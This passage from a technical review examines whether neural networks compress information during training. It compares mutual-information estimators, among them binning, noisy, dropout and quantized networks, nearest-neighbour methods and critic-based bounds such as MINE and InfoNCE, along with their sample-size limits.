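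Adaptive bins remove a real defect, since a value for one layer should not depend on the largest activation in another. But they also measure something different, because fixed bins measure how many inputs a layer separates by a given absolute distance, while adaptive bins measure how many it separates relative to its own spread.

In the three-neuron model, using 30 adaptive bins removes both the fall in mutual information for tanh and the rise for ReLU. The tanh unit has 4.91 bits at every weight, because each bin holds an equal share of the inputs however tightly tanh squeezes them together. The ReLU unit has about 3.35 bits at every weight.

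They disappear only while the activations remain distinct in the computer's arithmetic. In double precision, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its argument exceeds about 19. At w = 100, 85% of the inputs give exactly 1 or −1, and the adaptive value drops to about 2.1 bits. Saturation can therefore still cause compression in a tanh network under adaptive bins, but it has to be much more severe. Compression can also come from changes in how the units of a layer vary together, which the model leaves out.

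The adaptive noise also has a weakness. Chelombiev and colleagues describe multiplying the variance of the noise by the largest activation. If all the activations grow by a factor of 100, the standard deviation of the noise grows only by a factor of 10. The noise is then ten times smaller relative to the activations, so the measured information can rise merely because the activations have grown. Multiplying the standard deviation by the largest activation instead would avoid this.

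Chelombiev and colleagues concede that they did not derive their methods rigorously and that their networks were very small. They found a significant correlation between compression and accuracy in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

### Two other methods

Morteza Noshad and colleagues answered with a new estimator called EDGE. It groups nearby points using a hash function, which tends to give similar vectors the same code. It then counts how often each group of inputs occurs with each group of activations, and combines several estimates made this way to reduce bias. Lorenzen and colleagues report that Noshad's group saw both phases when they applied EDGE to the ReLU case that Saxe and colleagues had raised as a counterexample.

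Lower bias helps when samples are few, but it can't make the exact information in a deterministic network more informative. EDGE's groups have the same effect as bins, so its results show that compression appears in ReLU networks at some resolution. This is compatible with Saxe and colleagues finding none with their bins and noise.

Marylou Gabrié and colleagues calculated the information with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for very large systems with random components, instead of estimating it from samples. According to a referee's report published by the NeurIPS conference, they proved their formula for two-layer networks and found that it agreed well with exact values in deep linear ones. The referee wrote that the results suggest compression happens even in ReLU networks but isn't correlated with generalization.

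This result is a more serious challenge to a simple link between compression and saturation at both ends, because neither binning nor a small sample can explain it. But with continuous inputs, the mutual information between the input and a deterministic layer of this kind is finite only if some noise is assumed. The result also doesn't support the information bottleneck theory as a whole, because the compression was unrelated to how well the networks generalized.

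### Twenty studies compared

In 2020, Geiger compared 20 experiments. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. The table groups them by estimator. Two used both binning and kernel density estimation, so they count in both rows.

| Estimator | Compression | Mixed | No compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning or hashing | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Kernel density | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Other kernel methods | 0 | 1 | 1 |
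| Variational bounds or a second trained network | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact calculation, replica method or decision rule | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All eight studies that used binning or hashing found compression at least some of the time, and the five studies that never found compression used other estimators. The sample is small, and the studies also differ in their networks, datasets and training methods, so we can't attribute the whole pattern to the estimator. But the pattern is what we would expect if binning is especially sensitive to activations piling up near a limit. Geiger thinks the measured compression is often compatible with a geometric change, in which the activations shrink or cluster.

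The activation function predicts whether a study finds compression less well than the contrast between tanh and ReLU suggested. Of the three studies that used only ReLU or its leaky variant, two found compression and one had mixed results. Two of the studies that found no compression included tanh networks. A third study that found no compression, by Yu and colleagues, used only the sigmoid, which flattens at both ends like tanh, and measured mutual information with a kernel method.

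## Do networks compress when their own activations are noisy or discrete?

When an analyst bins a network's activations or adds noise to them to measure I(X;T), it is hard to know how much of a measured fall comes from the network. Some researchers have therefore studied networks whose own activations are noisy or discrete. If a layer adds noise to its activations before passing them on, or can output only a few hundred different values, I(X;T) is finite because of how the network computes, and it can change as the weights change.

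### Noise at every layer

Ziv Goldfeld and his co-authors took this approach in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Each hidden unit computes its activation as usual, then adds a new random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Layer ℓ therefore outputs

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ

where f_ℓ is the layer's ordinary function and Z_ℓ is the noise, independent in every unit. The output layer has no noise. The next layer receives the noisy activations, so the data processing inequality holds, which analysis noise does not guarantee.

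Internal noise, whose level s the researcher still has to choose, also changes the rescaling problem. In the earlier linear example with s = 0.1, multiplying the first weight by ten and dividing the next by ten still raises I(X;T), but it now also reduces the noise in the output from 0.1 to 0.01, so the two networks behave differently.

The noise should not change much about what the network learns, or the results will have little bearing on ordinary networks. To check this, the researchers trained convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on the MNIST digits. Averaged over eight runs, the network without noise made 50 errors on the validation images. Training with s = 0.1 gave 51 errors, s = 0.2 gave 86, and s = 0.5 gave 2,200. At low noise levels, the activation vectors also pointed in similar directions to those of the noise-free network. The researchers switched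 the noise off for testing, so the error counts show that training with noise can produce a good network but don't measure how well it works with the noise on.

### Estimating the information by sampling

Even with known noise, I(X;T) has no simple formula, because noise from the early layers passes through several nonlinear functions. The researchers estimated the two entropies in I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X) separately. For h(T), they ran many inputs through the network, recorded the layer's activations just before it added its own noise, and placed a normal distribution of width s on each. They calculated the entropy of this mixture by random sampling. For h(T|X), they ran the same input through the network many times, with new noise in the earlier layers each time, and repeated the calculation. In the first layer, h(T|X) is the entropy of the noise, which is known exactly.

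For a layer of d units with activations between −1 and 1, and n samples, the average error is at most

[8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/s²)] / (4√n)

where c does not depend on n or d. The result is in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. Quadrupling the samples halves the bound, but every extra unit multiplies the first term by c. A better method could not avoid this. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, proved that any good estimator for this problem needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

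The bound also requires many samples for small networks. In the 12-bit task, guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits) would have taken 4 billion samples. The researchers used 4 million, after finding that more samples did not change the estimate. They warn in their appendix that a stable estimate can still be biased, and give a formula for the number of samples needed in the worst case. With s = 0.005, that number is about 280,000 for a three-unit layer, 16 million for a four-unit layer, and more than 10¹⁷ for a ten-unit layer. The real errors may be much smaller, since the 12-bit task has only 4,096 inputs, each producing a small cluster of activations. But the theoretical guarantee of the published curves' accuracy is weaker than the word "rigorous" in the paper's abstract suggests.

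### Compression as clustering

The paper explains compression with a single tanh unit that has four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and 3 has the other. The noise level is s = 0.01. The weight w starts at zero and grows during training, and the unit learns a bias of about −2.3w, which puts the steep part of tanh between the two classes.

The table gives the activations before noise is added, and the resulting information, for three weights. The last column is based on the same activations without noise, sorted into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

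| Weight w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | I(X;T) with noise | Binned information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.999, 0.970 | 0.8 bits | 0.8 bits |

At w = 0, all four activations coincide and the information is zero. By w = 0.5, they are far enough apart to stay distinct despite the noise, and each has its own bin. At w = 1, the first two differ by less than the noise and share a bin. At w = 3, the activations for all three inputs of the first class have merged. The information therefore rises and then falls in two steps. In the paper's own training run, these two drops came after roughly 1,000 and 10,000 updates.

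Without noise, the unit gives four different activations in every row, so its exact information is always 2 bits. The binned value still falls because inputs of the same class have moved into the same bin. The paper explains the earlier experiments on deterministic networks in the same way. The reported compression of I(X;T) could not have occurred, but the activations did cluster, which lowered the binned value.

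The effect depends on the noise level s. With enough noise, the three inputs of the first class are indistinguishable at every weight, and the information rises as the two classes separate and never falls.

The same thing happened in whole networks. The researchers trained noisy versions of the seven-layer network for the 12-bit task:

| Hidden units | Noise s | Test accuracy | I(X;T) late in training |
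|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Falls clearly |
| tanh | 0.01 | 97% | Falls very little |
| tanh, weights kept nearly orthonormal | 0.005 | 98% | Almost no fall |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 96% | Almost no fall |
| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Falls |

In the first network, the information in the three-unit fifth hidden layer rose until epoch 28 while the activations spread out along a curve. From about epoch 80, the information fell as the activations gathered into clusters, which saturation later pushed into opposite corners of the cube of possible tanh outputs.

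The third row comes closest to an experimental test of the explanation. The researchers added a penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal (length 1 and at right angles to one another). Most units then stayed away from the flat ends of tanh, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared.

Activations can also cluster without saturating. The linear network compressed because its narrow layers projected the inputs into fewer dimensions, where some of them landed close together. Saxe and colleagues had found no compression in linear networks, but their hidden layer was as wide as the input, so it did not have to merge inputs. A network with two leaky ReLU units also compressed, although the researchers chose its starting weights to illustrate the point. In the ordinary ReLU network, many activations piled up at zero while others moved away along the positive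 axis, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

Part of this link follows from the definition, because merging clusters lowers the information when the noise is weak. The claim that training merges inputs of the same class needed separate evidence, since I(X;T) is calculated without the labels. The paper therefore also plots the distances between pairs of activation vectors. From the third layer on, the tanh network without the weight penalty formed clusters made up mostly of inputs from one class.

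In the second row of the table, doubling the noise almost removed the compression, although the activations still clustered and the accuracy was the same. Adding noise inside the network makes I(X;T) meaningful, but whether I(X;T) falls still depends on the noise level that the researchers chose.

They also binned the activations of the noisy networks, with bins ten times as wide as s. The binned values differed from I(X;T) but rose and fell with it, which supports binning as a measure of clustering in small layers. Binning failed in the convolutional network for MNIST, where every layer stayed close to log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, throughout training, even with two bins per unit. Yet distances between activations showed the last two layers separating the classes after a single epoch, and most individual units in the third layer lost binned information over training. A layer can thus cluster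 its inputs while the binned information for the whole layer barely changes.

### Dropout noise

Few people train networks with Gaussian noise on every unit, but many use dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers during training to prevent overfitting. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) asked whether dropout makes I(X;T) finite when the inputs are continuous.

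The most common kind, binary dropout, switches each unit off at random. It leaves the information infinite. If B is the pattern of units that are on, then

I(X;T) ≥ I(X;T|B) − H(B)

A layer of N units has at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so H(B) is at most N bits. But sometimes every unit is on, and the layer then behaves like a deterministic one, with infinite information. Even if this happens only once in a million passes, the average I(X;T|B) is infinite, and it remains infinite after subtracting N bits. Any finite estimate is therefore, in the paper's words, "infinitely wrong", provided the activation function meets the conditions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem, which the proof relies on.

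Dropout with continuous noise makes the information finite. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a normal random number with mean 1. Information dropout uses log-normal noise, whose strength the network learns for each input. The proof requires bounded inputs and nonzero activations that are not too concentrated near zero. ReLU networks meet the second requirement if the input has a bounded density on a bounded region. If the network has no skip connections, the information is then finite in the first such dropout layer and every layer after it.

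The condition about zero exists because the noise is proportional to the activation, so a tiny activation has almost no noise. For the same reason, how hard it is to tell two activations apart under dropout depends on their ratio. Activations of 1 and 1.1 are as hard to tell apart as 100 and 110, so multiplying all the activations by ten leaves I(X;T) unchanged. Adding 100 to all of them would lower I(X;T), because the gaps between them would be small compared with the noise.

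Adilova and colleagues estimated I(X;T) for Gaussian dropout with a mixture of normal distributions, much as Goldfeld's group had done, but with wider components for larger activations. They applied it to two networks trained on MNIST and to ResNet18, a larger network trained on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. The three networks reached accuracies between 94% and 99%. In each, the new estimate fell during training, while the binned estimate did not fall at any bin size. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the binned estimate is the one that shows compression.

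They suggest that either the compression is not the kind of geometric clustering that binning detects, or the binned estimate had too few samples. The second explanation is plausible for ResNet18, where they measured a layer of 128 units, because the estimate may have stayed at its maximum of log₂ N and so could not show a decrease.

The new estimates are large enough to warrant caution. I(X;T) was often orders of magnitude larger than I(T;Y), which cannot exceed 3.3 bits with ten equally common classes. A sample from a mixture with one component for each of 60,000 images can carry at most 15.9 bits about which image it came from. If the Gaussian method gave values much larger than 15.9 bits, they came from the numerical approximation. For information dropout, the estimate is an upper bound with no such ceiling, so it can be large even if the true value is not.

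The information dropout results also need a different reading, because training explicitly penalizes an upper bound on I(X;T). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a weak penalty gave clear compression and a strong one almost none, perhaps because the strong penalty kept I(X;T) low from the start. In a network with only a quarter of the filters, I(X;T) rose throughout training, even with the weak penalty, until it reached the level to which it had fallen in the full-size network. The penalty seems to set the final value of I(X;T), and the size of the network affects whether I(X;T) rises or falls to reach it. The paper concludes that its results strongly indicate a compression phase but do not settle the information bottleneck hypothesis.

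### Networks that round their own activations

Lorenzen and colleagues built networks that bin their own activations using quantization, which stores numbers at low precision so that a network can run on a phone or another small device. With 8-bit quantization, each activation has one of 256 evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest activation in its layer. The networks rounded each layer's activations during training, before passing them on, so they learned to work with the rounded values. Only the gradient calculation used full precision.

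When a network rounds its activations, each layer's output is a discrete variable, and I(X;T) is its entropy. It can be calculated by running every input in the dataset through the network and counting how often each combination of rounded activations occurs, without further binning or added noise. The rounding range also adjusts to each layer's activations from epoch to epoch, so the result does not change if they all grow together, although one very large activation can push the others into fewer levels.

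Fifty networks of each type trained on the 12-bit task for 8,000 epochs and reached accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. The output layer first gained information about the input and then lost it, whether the hidden units used tanh or ReLU. This is unsurprising because the output layer used softmax, which turns two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, so it has only 256 possible states, or 8 bits. As the network grows more confident, its probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the layer stops using most of these states.

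With tanh, only the last hidden layer compressed, and a small early drop in information interrupted its fitting phase. Information in the earlier layers stayed high and almost constant. With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed, and the last one gained a little information after about 1,800 epochs. These results largely support Saxe and colleagues on ReLU, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby on one layer of the tanh network.

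Lorenzen and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that the original findings were not artifacts of binning. When they binned the activations of an ordinary tanh network into 30 intervals, they saw two phases in every layer they could distinguish. With 256 bins, the plot looked much like that of the 8-bit network, where only the last hidden layer and the output compressed. Compression still appears in those two layers with finer bins, but its apparent spread through the rest of the network depends on coarse ones.

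They also varied the precision. At 32 bits, hardly any information was lost between layers. At 4 bits, or 16 levels, more layers separated on the information plane and the tanh results resembled the original ones, but the networks were slightly less accurate. They infer that coarse binning discards details the network needs. The original 30 bins fall between 16 levels and the 256 levels that did little harm, so the experiment does not directly show how much accuracy would be lost at 30 levels.

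The MNIST experiments used ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. The narrow layers showed small compression phases after about 1,500 epochs, but the two-unit layer limited accuracy to around 90%. Most of the wider networks tested reached about 95% or more. The more expressive of these had almost constant, maximal information in every hidden layer, so the exact measurement was informative mainly in the narrow, less accurate network.

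### Exact for which inputs?

Lorenzen and colleagues describe their values as exact, which is correct for the 12-bit task because they counted every possible input. The MNIST images, however, are a sample of the digits people might write, so the value is exact for those images but only a plug-in estimate for handwritten digits in general. Lorenzen and colleagues note that they do not consider the uncertainty from a finite sample.

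A layer of eight 8-bit units has 2⁶⁴ possible states, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so its entropy could be as high as 64 bits. A plug-in estimate from the 70,000 images in the full MNIST dataset cannot exceed 16.1 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, calculate that a reliable estimate for a layer of this size would take about 10³⁵ samples, which is one reason they studied units with only two possible outputs. Their criterion is very strict, because it requires enough samples to make the plug-in estimator as good as any other in the worst case. Miller's formula for the bias gives about 1.3 × 10²⁰ samples for an error of 0.1 bits if all the states are possible, which is still too many to collect.

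A trained layer may use only a small fraction of its states, in which case far fewer samples would be enough. But Nothnagel and Geiger point out that nobody knows this fraction in advance, and that estimates close to log₂ N early in training suggest the sample was too small. Even the two-unit layer has 65,536 states. If digits in general were spread evenly across them, the estimate from 70,000 images would be about 0.7 bits too low.

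The distinction matters most for the wide networks. A constant value of log₂ N shows that no two images in the dataset shared an activation vector. It does not show that the layer preserves everything about handwritten digits, and the information in the population could rise or fall by many bits without changing the measured value. A fall below log₂ N is more informative, since it means that some images in the dataset now share an activation vector.

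### What carries over to ordinary networks

An ordinary network in use has no noise and stores its activations at 16 or 32 bits. One can think of it as the limit of the noisy or discrete networks as the noise shrinks or the precision grows. In the 12-bit task, I(X;T) approaches a constant 12 bits in this limit, as it nearly did in the 32-bit networks, so the compression measured at s = 0.005 or at 8 bits does not show that an ordinary network loses information. Dropout has a similar limitation, because practitioners normally switch it off after training, and for continuous inputs the exact information is then usually infinite again.

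The clustering can also occur in deterministic networks, because it does not depend on noise. Goldfeld's group saw it in the distances between activations of a deterministic convolutional network, and networks trained with weak noise had activations similar to those of networks trained without it. The evidence that ordinary networks cluster inputs of the same class in some layers is stronger than the evidence that they lose information about which input they received. The three approaches also gave different results about where compression occurs. The ReLU networks on the 12-bit task showed little or none, the narrow quantized ReLU network on MNIST showed some, and ResNet18 with Gaussian dropout showed a great deal. Because these experiments differ in data, architecture and noise, they cannot show which of these factors explains the different results.

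## Can information be estimated in layers with hundreds of dimensions or more?

Noise inside a network makes I(X;T) finite, but the analyst still has to estimate it from a limited number of activation vectors. In a wide layer this requires strong assumptions about the data, and estimators differ mainly in the assumptions they rely on.

Binning makes the fewest assumptions, but it is the first method to fail as the number of dimensions grows. Even a narrow layer of ten units, with 30 bins per unit, has 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, possible patterns. At a million inputs per second, it would take almost 19 years to collect one sample per pattern. In wider layers the binned estimate stays near its maximum, as it did in the convolutional network that Goldfeld's group trained on MNIST.

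Assuming that the distribution is smooth doesn't help much on its own. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if each variable ranges over a length A, and the finest detail in the distribution has size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)ᴷ samples, where K is the number of dimensions of both variables together. With A/a = 10 and K = 10, that means far more than ten billion samples. They report that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

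### Distances to the nearest neighbours

The most popular alternative to bins comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004). It lets the data set the resolution, which is finer where samples are dense. For N pairs of an input and an activation vector, it works as follows:

1. Define the distance between two pairs as the larger of their distance in X and their distance in T.
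2. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 1 or 5.
3. Count how many other samples lie closer than this in X alone (n_X), and how many lie closer in T alone (n_T).
4. Average over all the pairs and calculate

I(X;T) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_T + 1)⟩

The result is in nats, ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets stand for the average. If X and T are unrelated, samples that are close in X are no more likely than others to be close in T. With 10,000 samples and k = 1, the search then has to take in about 100 samples in each variable to find one neighbour that is close in both, because 1/100 × 1/100 of 10,000 is 1. With natural logarithms in place of ψ, the formula gives ln 10,000 − 2 ln 100 = 0. If X and T are related, samples that are close in X tend to be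 close in T as well, and the search ends sooner. If it took in only about 10 samples in each variable, the formula would give 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits.

The derivation needs two approximations. The logarithm of the probability within the distance to the k-th neighbour averages ψ(k) − ψ(N) for any distribution, but to turn this probability into a density, Kraskov and his co-authors assume that the density is constant throughout the neighbourhood. They use the same distance for X, T and the pair so that the errors from this assumption tend to cancel. The second approximation comes from sharing this distance, which is exactly right only for the variable in which the k-th neighbour lies farther away. For every distribution they tried, the estimate for unrelated variables was zero apart from random scatter, but they could not prove that this always holds.

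Mutual information is hard to estimate when the variables are strongly related. With k = 1, the formula cannot give more than ψ(N) − ψ(2), which is about 12.7 bits for 10,000 samples. In *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) proved that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true information. For two one-dimensional variables and k = 1, estimating 20 bits to within 1 bit takes at least 520,000 samples, and every further bit doubles that number. This happens because the estimator assumes that density is constant throughout the box around the samples, which is wrong when one variable almost determines the other and the samples lie along a thin strip.

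Gao and his co-authors replace the box with a smaller one, rotated to line up with the neighbours. In tests with 5,000 samples of noisy curves, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise shrank, while the original levelled off. The correction assumes the relationship is close to a straight line within each neighbourhood. It would also need many more neighbours in a wide layer. They used k = 5, but five neighbours span at most five dimensions, so in a layer of 500 units the rotated box would have no volume.

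In a wide layer, even the nearest activation vectors may be far apart. If 500 units have independent normal activations with variance 1, two random activation vectors are about 31.6 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 others is still about 28 away. The density is far from constant over such a distance.

### Training a critic

Another family of estimators trains a second neural network, called a critic, to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. A true pair is an input with its own activation vector, and a shuffled pair is an input with the activation vector of some other input. The more the two kinds of pair differ, the more information X and T share. The critic gives each pair a score f(x,t), and for any choice of scores

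I(X;T) ≥ average of f over true pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved this inequality. The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability among true pairs to its probability among shuffled ones. MINE, which Mohamed Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the critic to maximize the right-hand side and uses the resulting value as its estimate of the mutual information.

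Suppose X is a fair coin toss and T is a copy of it, so they share 1 bit of information. True pairs always match, and half of the shuffled pairs do. If the critic scores a match 3 and a mismatch 0, the bound is 3 − ln(½e³ + ½) = 0.64 nats, or 0.93 bits. Scoring matches higher brings the bound closer to 1 bit.

The average of e^f is hard to estimate from samples because very rare pairs can dominate it. Suppose X now takes one of 2²⁰ equally likely values and T is again a copy, so the true information is 20 bits. Only about one shuffled pair in a million matches, so a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain no match. A flexible critic can then score every true pair 100 and every shuffled pair 0, which gives an estimate of 100 nats, or 144 bits. Scoring the true pairs 1,000 would give 1,000 nats. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of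 Mutual Information*, point out that an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of being absent from N samples. A cautious analyst would therefore allow for an unseen matching pair with that probability, which adds e¹⁰⁰/N to the average and lowers the estimate to ln N, or 10 bits for 1,000 samples. They also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

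InfoNCE, by Aaron van den Oord and colleagues, avoids runaway estimates by comparing each true pair with the other pairs in the same training batch. For a batch of B inputs, the estimate is

(1/B) Σᵢ ln [ e^f(xᵢ,tᵢ) / ( (1/B) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,tⱼ) ) ]

The sum in the denominator includes the true pair, so the ratio cannot exceed B and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ B bits. With a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits. If the critic scores each true pair 10 and the 127 others 0, it has separated them almost perfectly, and the estimate is 6.99 bits. The estimate would be the same whether the true information were 8 bits or 800. Raising the limit to 20 bits would require a batch of about a million inputs, and the critic would have to score a trillion pairs.

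This ceiling depends on the batch size, not the dataset size. An I(X;T) curve that levels off at 7 bits during training may therefore do so only because the analyst used batches of 128.

### What no lower bound can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos proved that the difficulty is not specific to critics. Consider any procedure that turns N samples into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution this number is at or below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then, for any distribution and N ≥ 50, the number is at most

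2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. This is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, even if the true value is in the thousands.

The proof uses two variables that an analyst can't reliably tell apart from the samples. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 samples of a variable with a huge number of rare values, and all 1,000 are different. A variable with only 100 million equally likely values would also give 1,000 different samples more than 99% of the time, and its entropy is just 26.6 bits. A guaranteed lower bound on entropy must hold for the variable with fewer values, so it can't be much above 26.6 bits for the other one either. Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so the same limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information.

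*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a related limit of ln N for lower bounds that, like MINE's, are calculated from separate samples of true and shuffled pairs. Guaranteeing one more bit therefore requires doubling the number of samples, N.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution. An estimate of 150 bits can still be correct, and someone who knows more about the distribution may be able to guarantee it. It helps to know a limit on the number of possible values, or a formula for the distribution with only a few unknown parameters.

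Such knowledge is usually available for information about the label. With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. The analyst can train a simple classifier to predict the label from a layer's activations, then measure its cross-entropy on N new examples. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It cannot be lower than H(Y|T) on average, so a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits implies that I(T;Y) is at least about 3.0 bits. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the classifier never gives a label a probability too close to zero. I(T;Y), the vertical axis of the information plane, is therefore much easier to measure in a wide layer than I(X;T), the horizontal axis.

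For large values, McAllester and Stratos recommend a similar approach with two models. One model learns the distribution of T, the other learns the distribution of T for a given X, and the estimate is the difference between their cross-entropies. Each cross-entropy is at least as large as the entropy it approximates, but the difference can err in either direction, so this gives up any guarantee. They compared it with critics on two 128-dimensional normal variables, with batches of 128 samples and 3,000 training steps:

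| Estimator | True value 6.0 bits | True value 26.6 bits | True value 153.3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| MINE | 3.7 | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| Difference of entropies, normal model | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150.3 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic model | 6.0 | 26.6 | 150.3 |

These results are best cases, because every estimator was tuned to come as close as possible to the known answer. The two successful models also had a large advantage, since a normal or logistic formula describes this data well. A layer's activations have no such formula, and a poor model of T could make the difference too large or too small by many bits.

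### Data with few underlying dimensions

Abdelaleem and his co-authors replace the known formula with the weaker assumption that the relationship between the two variables involves only a few underlying dimensions. They argue that critics can then be accurate even when the variables themselves have hundreds of dimensions.

They tested this on data with known mutual information. They drew ten pairs of correlated normal variables that shared 4 bits in total, then passed each side through a fixed random neural network with 500 outputs. InfoNCE and SMILE, a version of MINE that limits how extreme the scores can be, both recovered about 4 bits from a few hundred samples, fewer than the number of outputs. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 pairs, InfoNCE found only part of the information even with about 100,000 samples, and it did no better with 500 pairs. The relationships in the 500-pair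 test were weaker as well as more numerous, with each pair carrying 0.008 bits instead of 0.4. For normal variables, they calculate that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows with the square of the number of underlying dimensions.

Higher mutual information was harder to estimate, even with ten underlying dimensions. When the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE's estimate stopped at its ceiling of 7 bits, and SMILE overestimated badly as the sample grew. A modified critic that adds noise to its internal summaries of the two variables stayed accurate.

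A real dataset does not come with its number of underlying dimensions, so they propose a series of checks:

- Hold back part of the data and stop training when the critic's estimate on that part reaches its peak. Report the estimate from the training data at that moment, because the held-back estimate tends to be too low.
- Let the critic summarize each variable with one number, then with more, until the estimate stops rising.
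- Divide the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on each part. If the average changes in a straight line, extrapolate it to infinite data. If it doesn't, report that the estimate failed.

The last check is a version of the extrapolation that neuroscientists use for spike trains. In the ten-pair test, it gave close to 4 bits from only 256 samples. The procedure allows for failure, which is rare among estimators for wide layers. But Abdelaleem and his co-authors concede that even when the extrapolation follows a straight line, the estimate may be wrong if the critic is too simple to represent the relationship.

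### Tests with a known answer

Most tests of estimators use artificial distributions. Paweł Czyż and colleagues built a standard set of 40 by applying invertible transformations, such as winding the data into a spiral, to distributions whose mutual information is known. The transformations make the data harder to analyse but leave the mutual information unchanged. On one of the tasks, with 50 dimensions on each side and a true value of 2.34 bits, ordinary InfoNCE gave 2.0 bits and the version with checks gave 2.31 ± 0.04.

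For more realistic data, Abdelaleem and his co-authors used pairs of MNIST digits. One image in each pair is a rotated and resized digit, and the other is a different example of the same digit covered with a noise pattern. Each image has 784 pixels, but the two in a pair share only the identity of the digit, so the true mutual information is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. Estimates from smaller subsets suggested that fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give an underestimate.

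They also tried color photographs with 3,072 values each, from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. When they trained the critic from scratch, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When they built it on a network already trained to recognize such pictures, the estimates settled quickly, at about 3 bits for ten classes and 4 bits for a hundred. They treat these values as a ceiling on what can be measured. The estimate for a hundred classes is below log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which they attribute to the similarity of some classes. Another explanation is that the pretrained network discards information in the photographs.

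These tests mostly resemble measuring I(T;Y), which is at most a few bits in a classification task. I(X;T) is often much larger. The tests have succeeded up to about 10 bits, but I(X;T) in the 12-bit task is already close to 12 bits when the noise is weak. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs, I(X;T) is infinite, whichever estimator is used.

### Compressing the activations first

An analyst can also reduce the data to a few numbers and then use a traditional estimator, instead of relying on a critic to find the underlying dimensions. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data into a short code and rebuild the data from it. If the autoencoder can rebuild the original exactly, the code has the same mutual information with any other variable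 as the original does.

If the code is lossy, there is no general limit on how much information it can lose. Butakov and his co-authors proved this for principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For example, a layer might have one direction with a variance of 100 that is unrelated to the input, and another with a variance of 1 that carries 5 bits about the input. Keeping only the first component would lose all 5 bits, even though it preserves about 99% of the variance.

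They tested the method on artificial images of blurred spots and rectangles, up to 32 by 32 pixels. Two numbers described each spot and four described each rectangle, so they could set the true mutual information in advance. With 5,000 samples, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator was accurate on the compressed images, while all the traditional estimators they tried failed completely on the uncompressed ones.

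They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST, with a small amount of Gaussian dropout after every layer to keep the information finite. An autoencoder reduced each image to four numbers, and principal component analysis reduced each layer's activations to four. Information about the input rose and fell several times during training, in patterns that varied by layer, and there was no clear large-scale compression phase. It first switched from rising to falling when the training error began to drop faster. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account, compression happens during the long, slow stage after the error has levelled off.

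The measured quantity is the information between two four-number summaries, one of the image and one of the layer. It can't exceed the information between the image and the layer themselves, but it can be far smaller. Other researchers have estimated that MNIST images have about 12 or 13 underlying dimensions, so four numbers probably leave out much of the image. The principal components of a layer can also change as the network trains. If a direction that carries information drops out of the top four, the measured value falls even though the layer has lost no information.

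### An estimator trained on simulated data

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained a neural network to predict mutual information directly from samples, using 625,000 simulated datasets for which the true value was known. Each dataset had 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. Once trained, the network is much faster than other neural estimators, which have to train a new critic for every dataset. Another version also predicts a range of plausible values.

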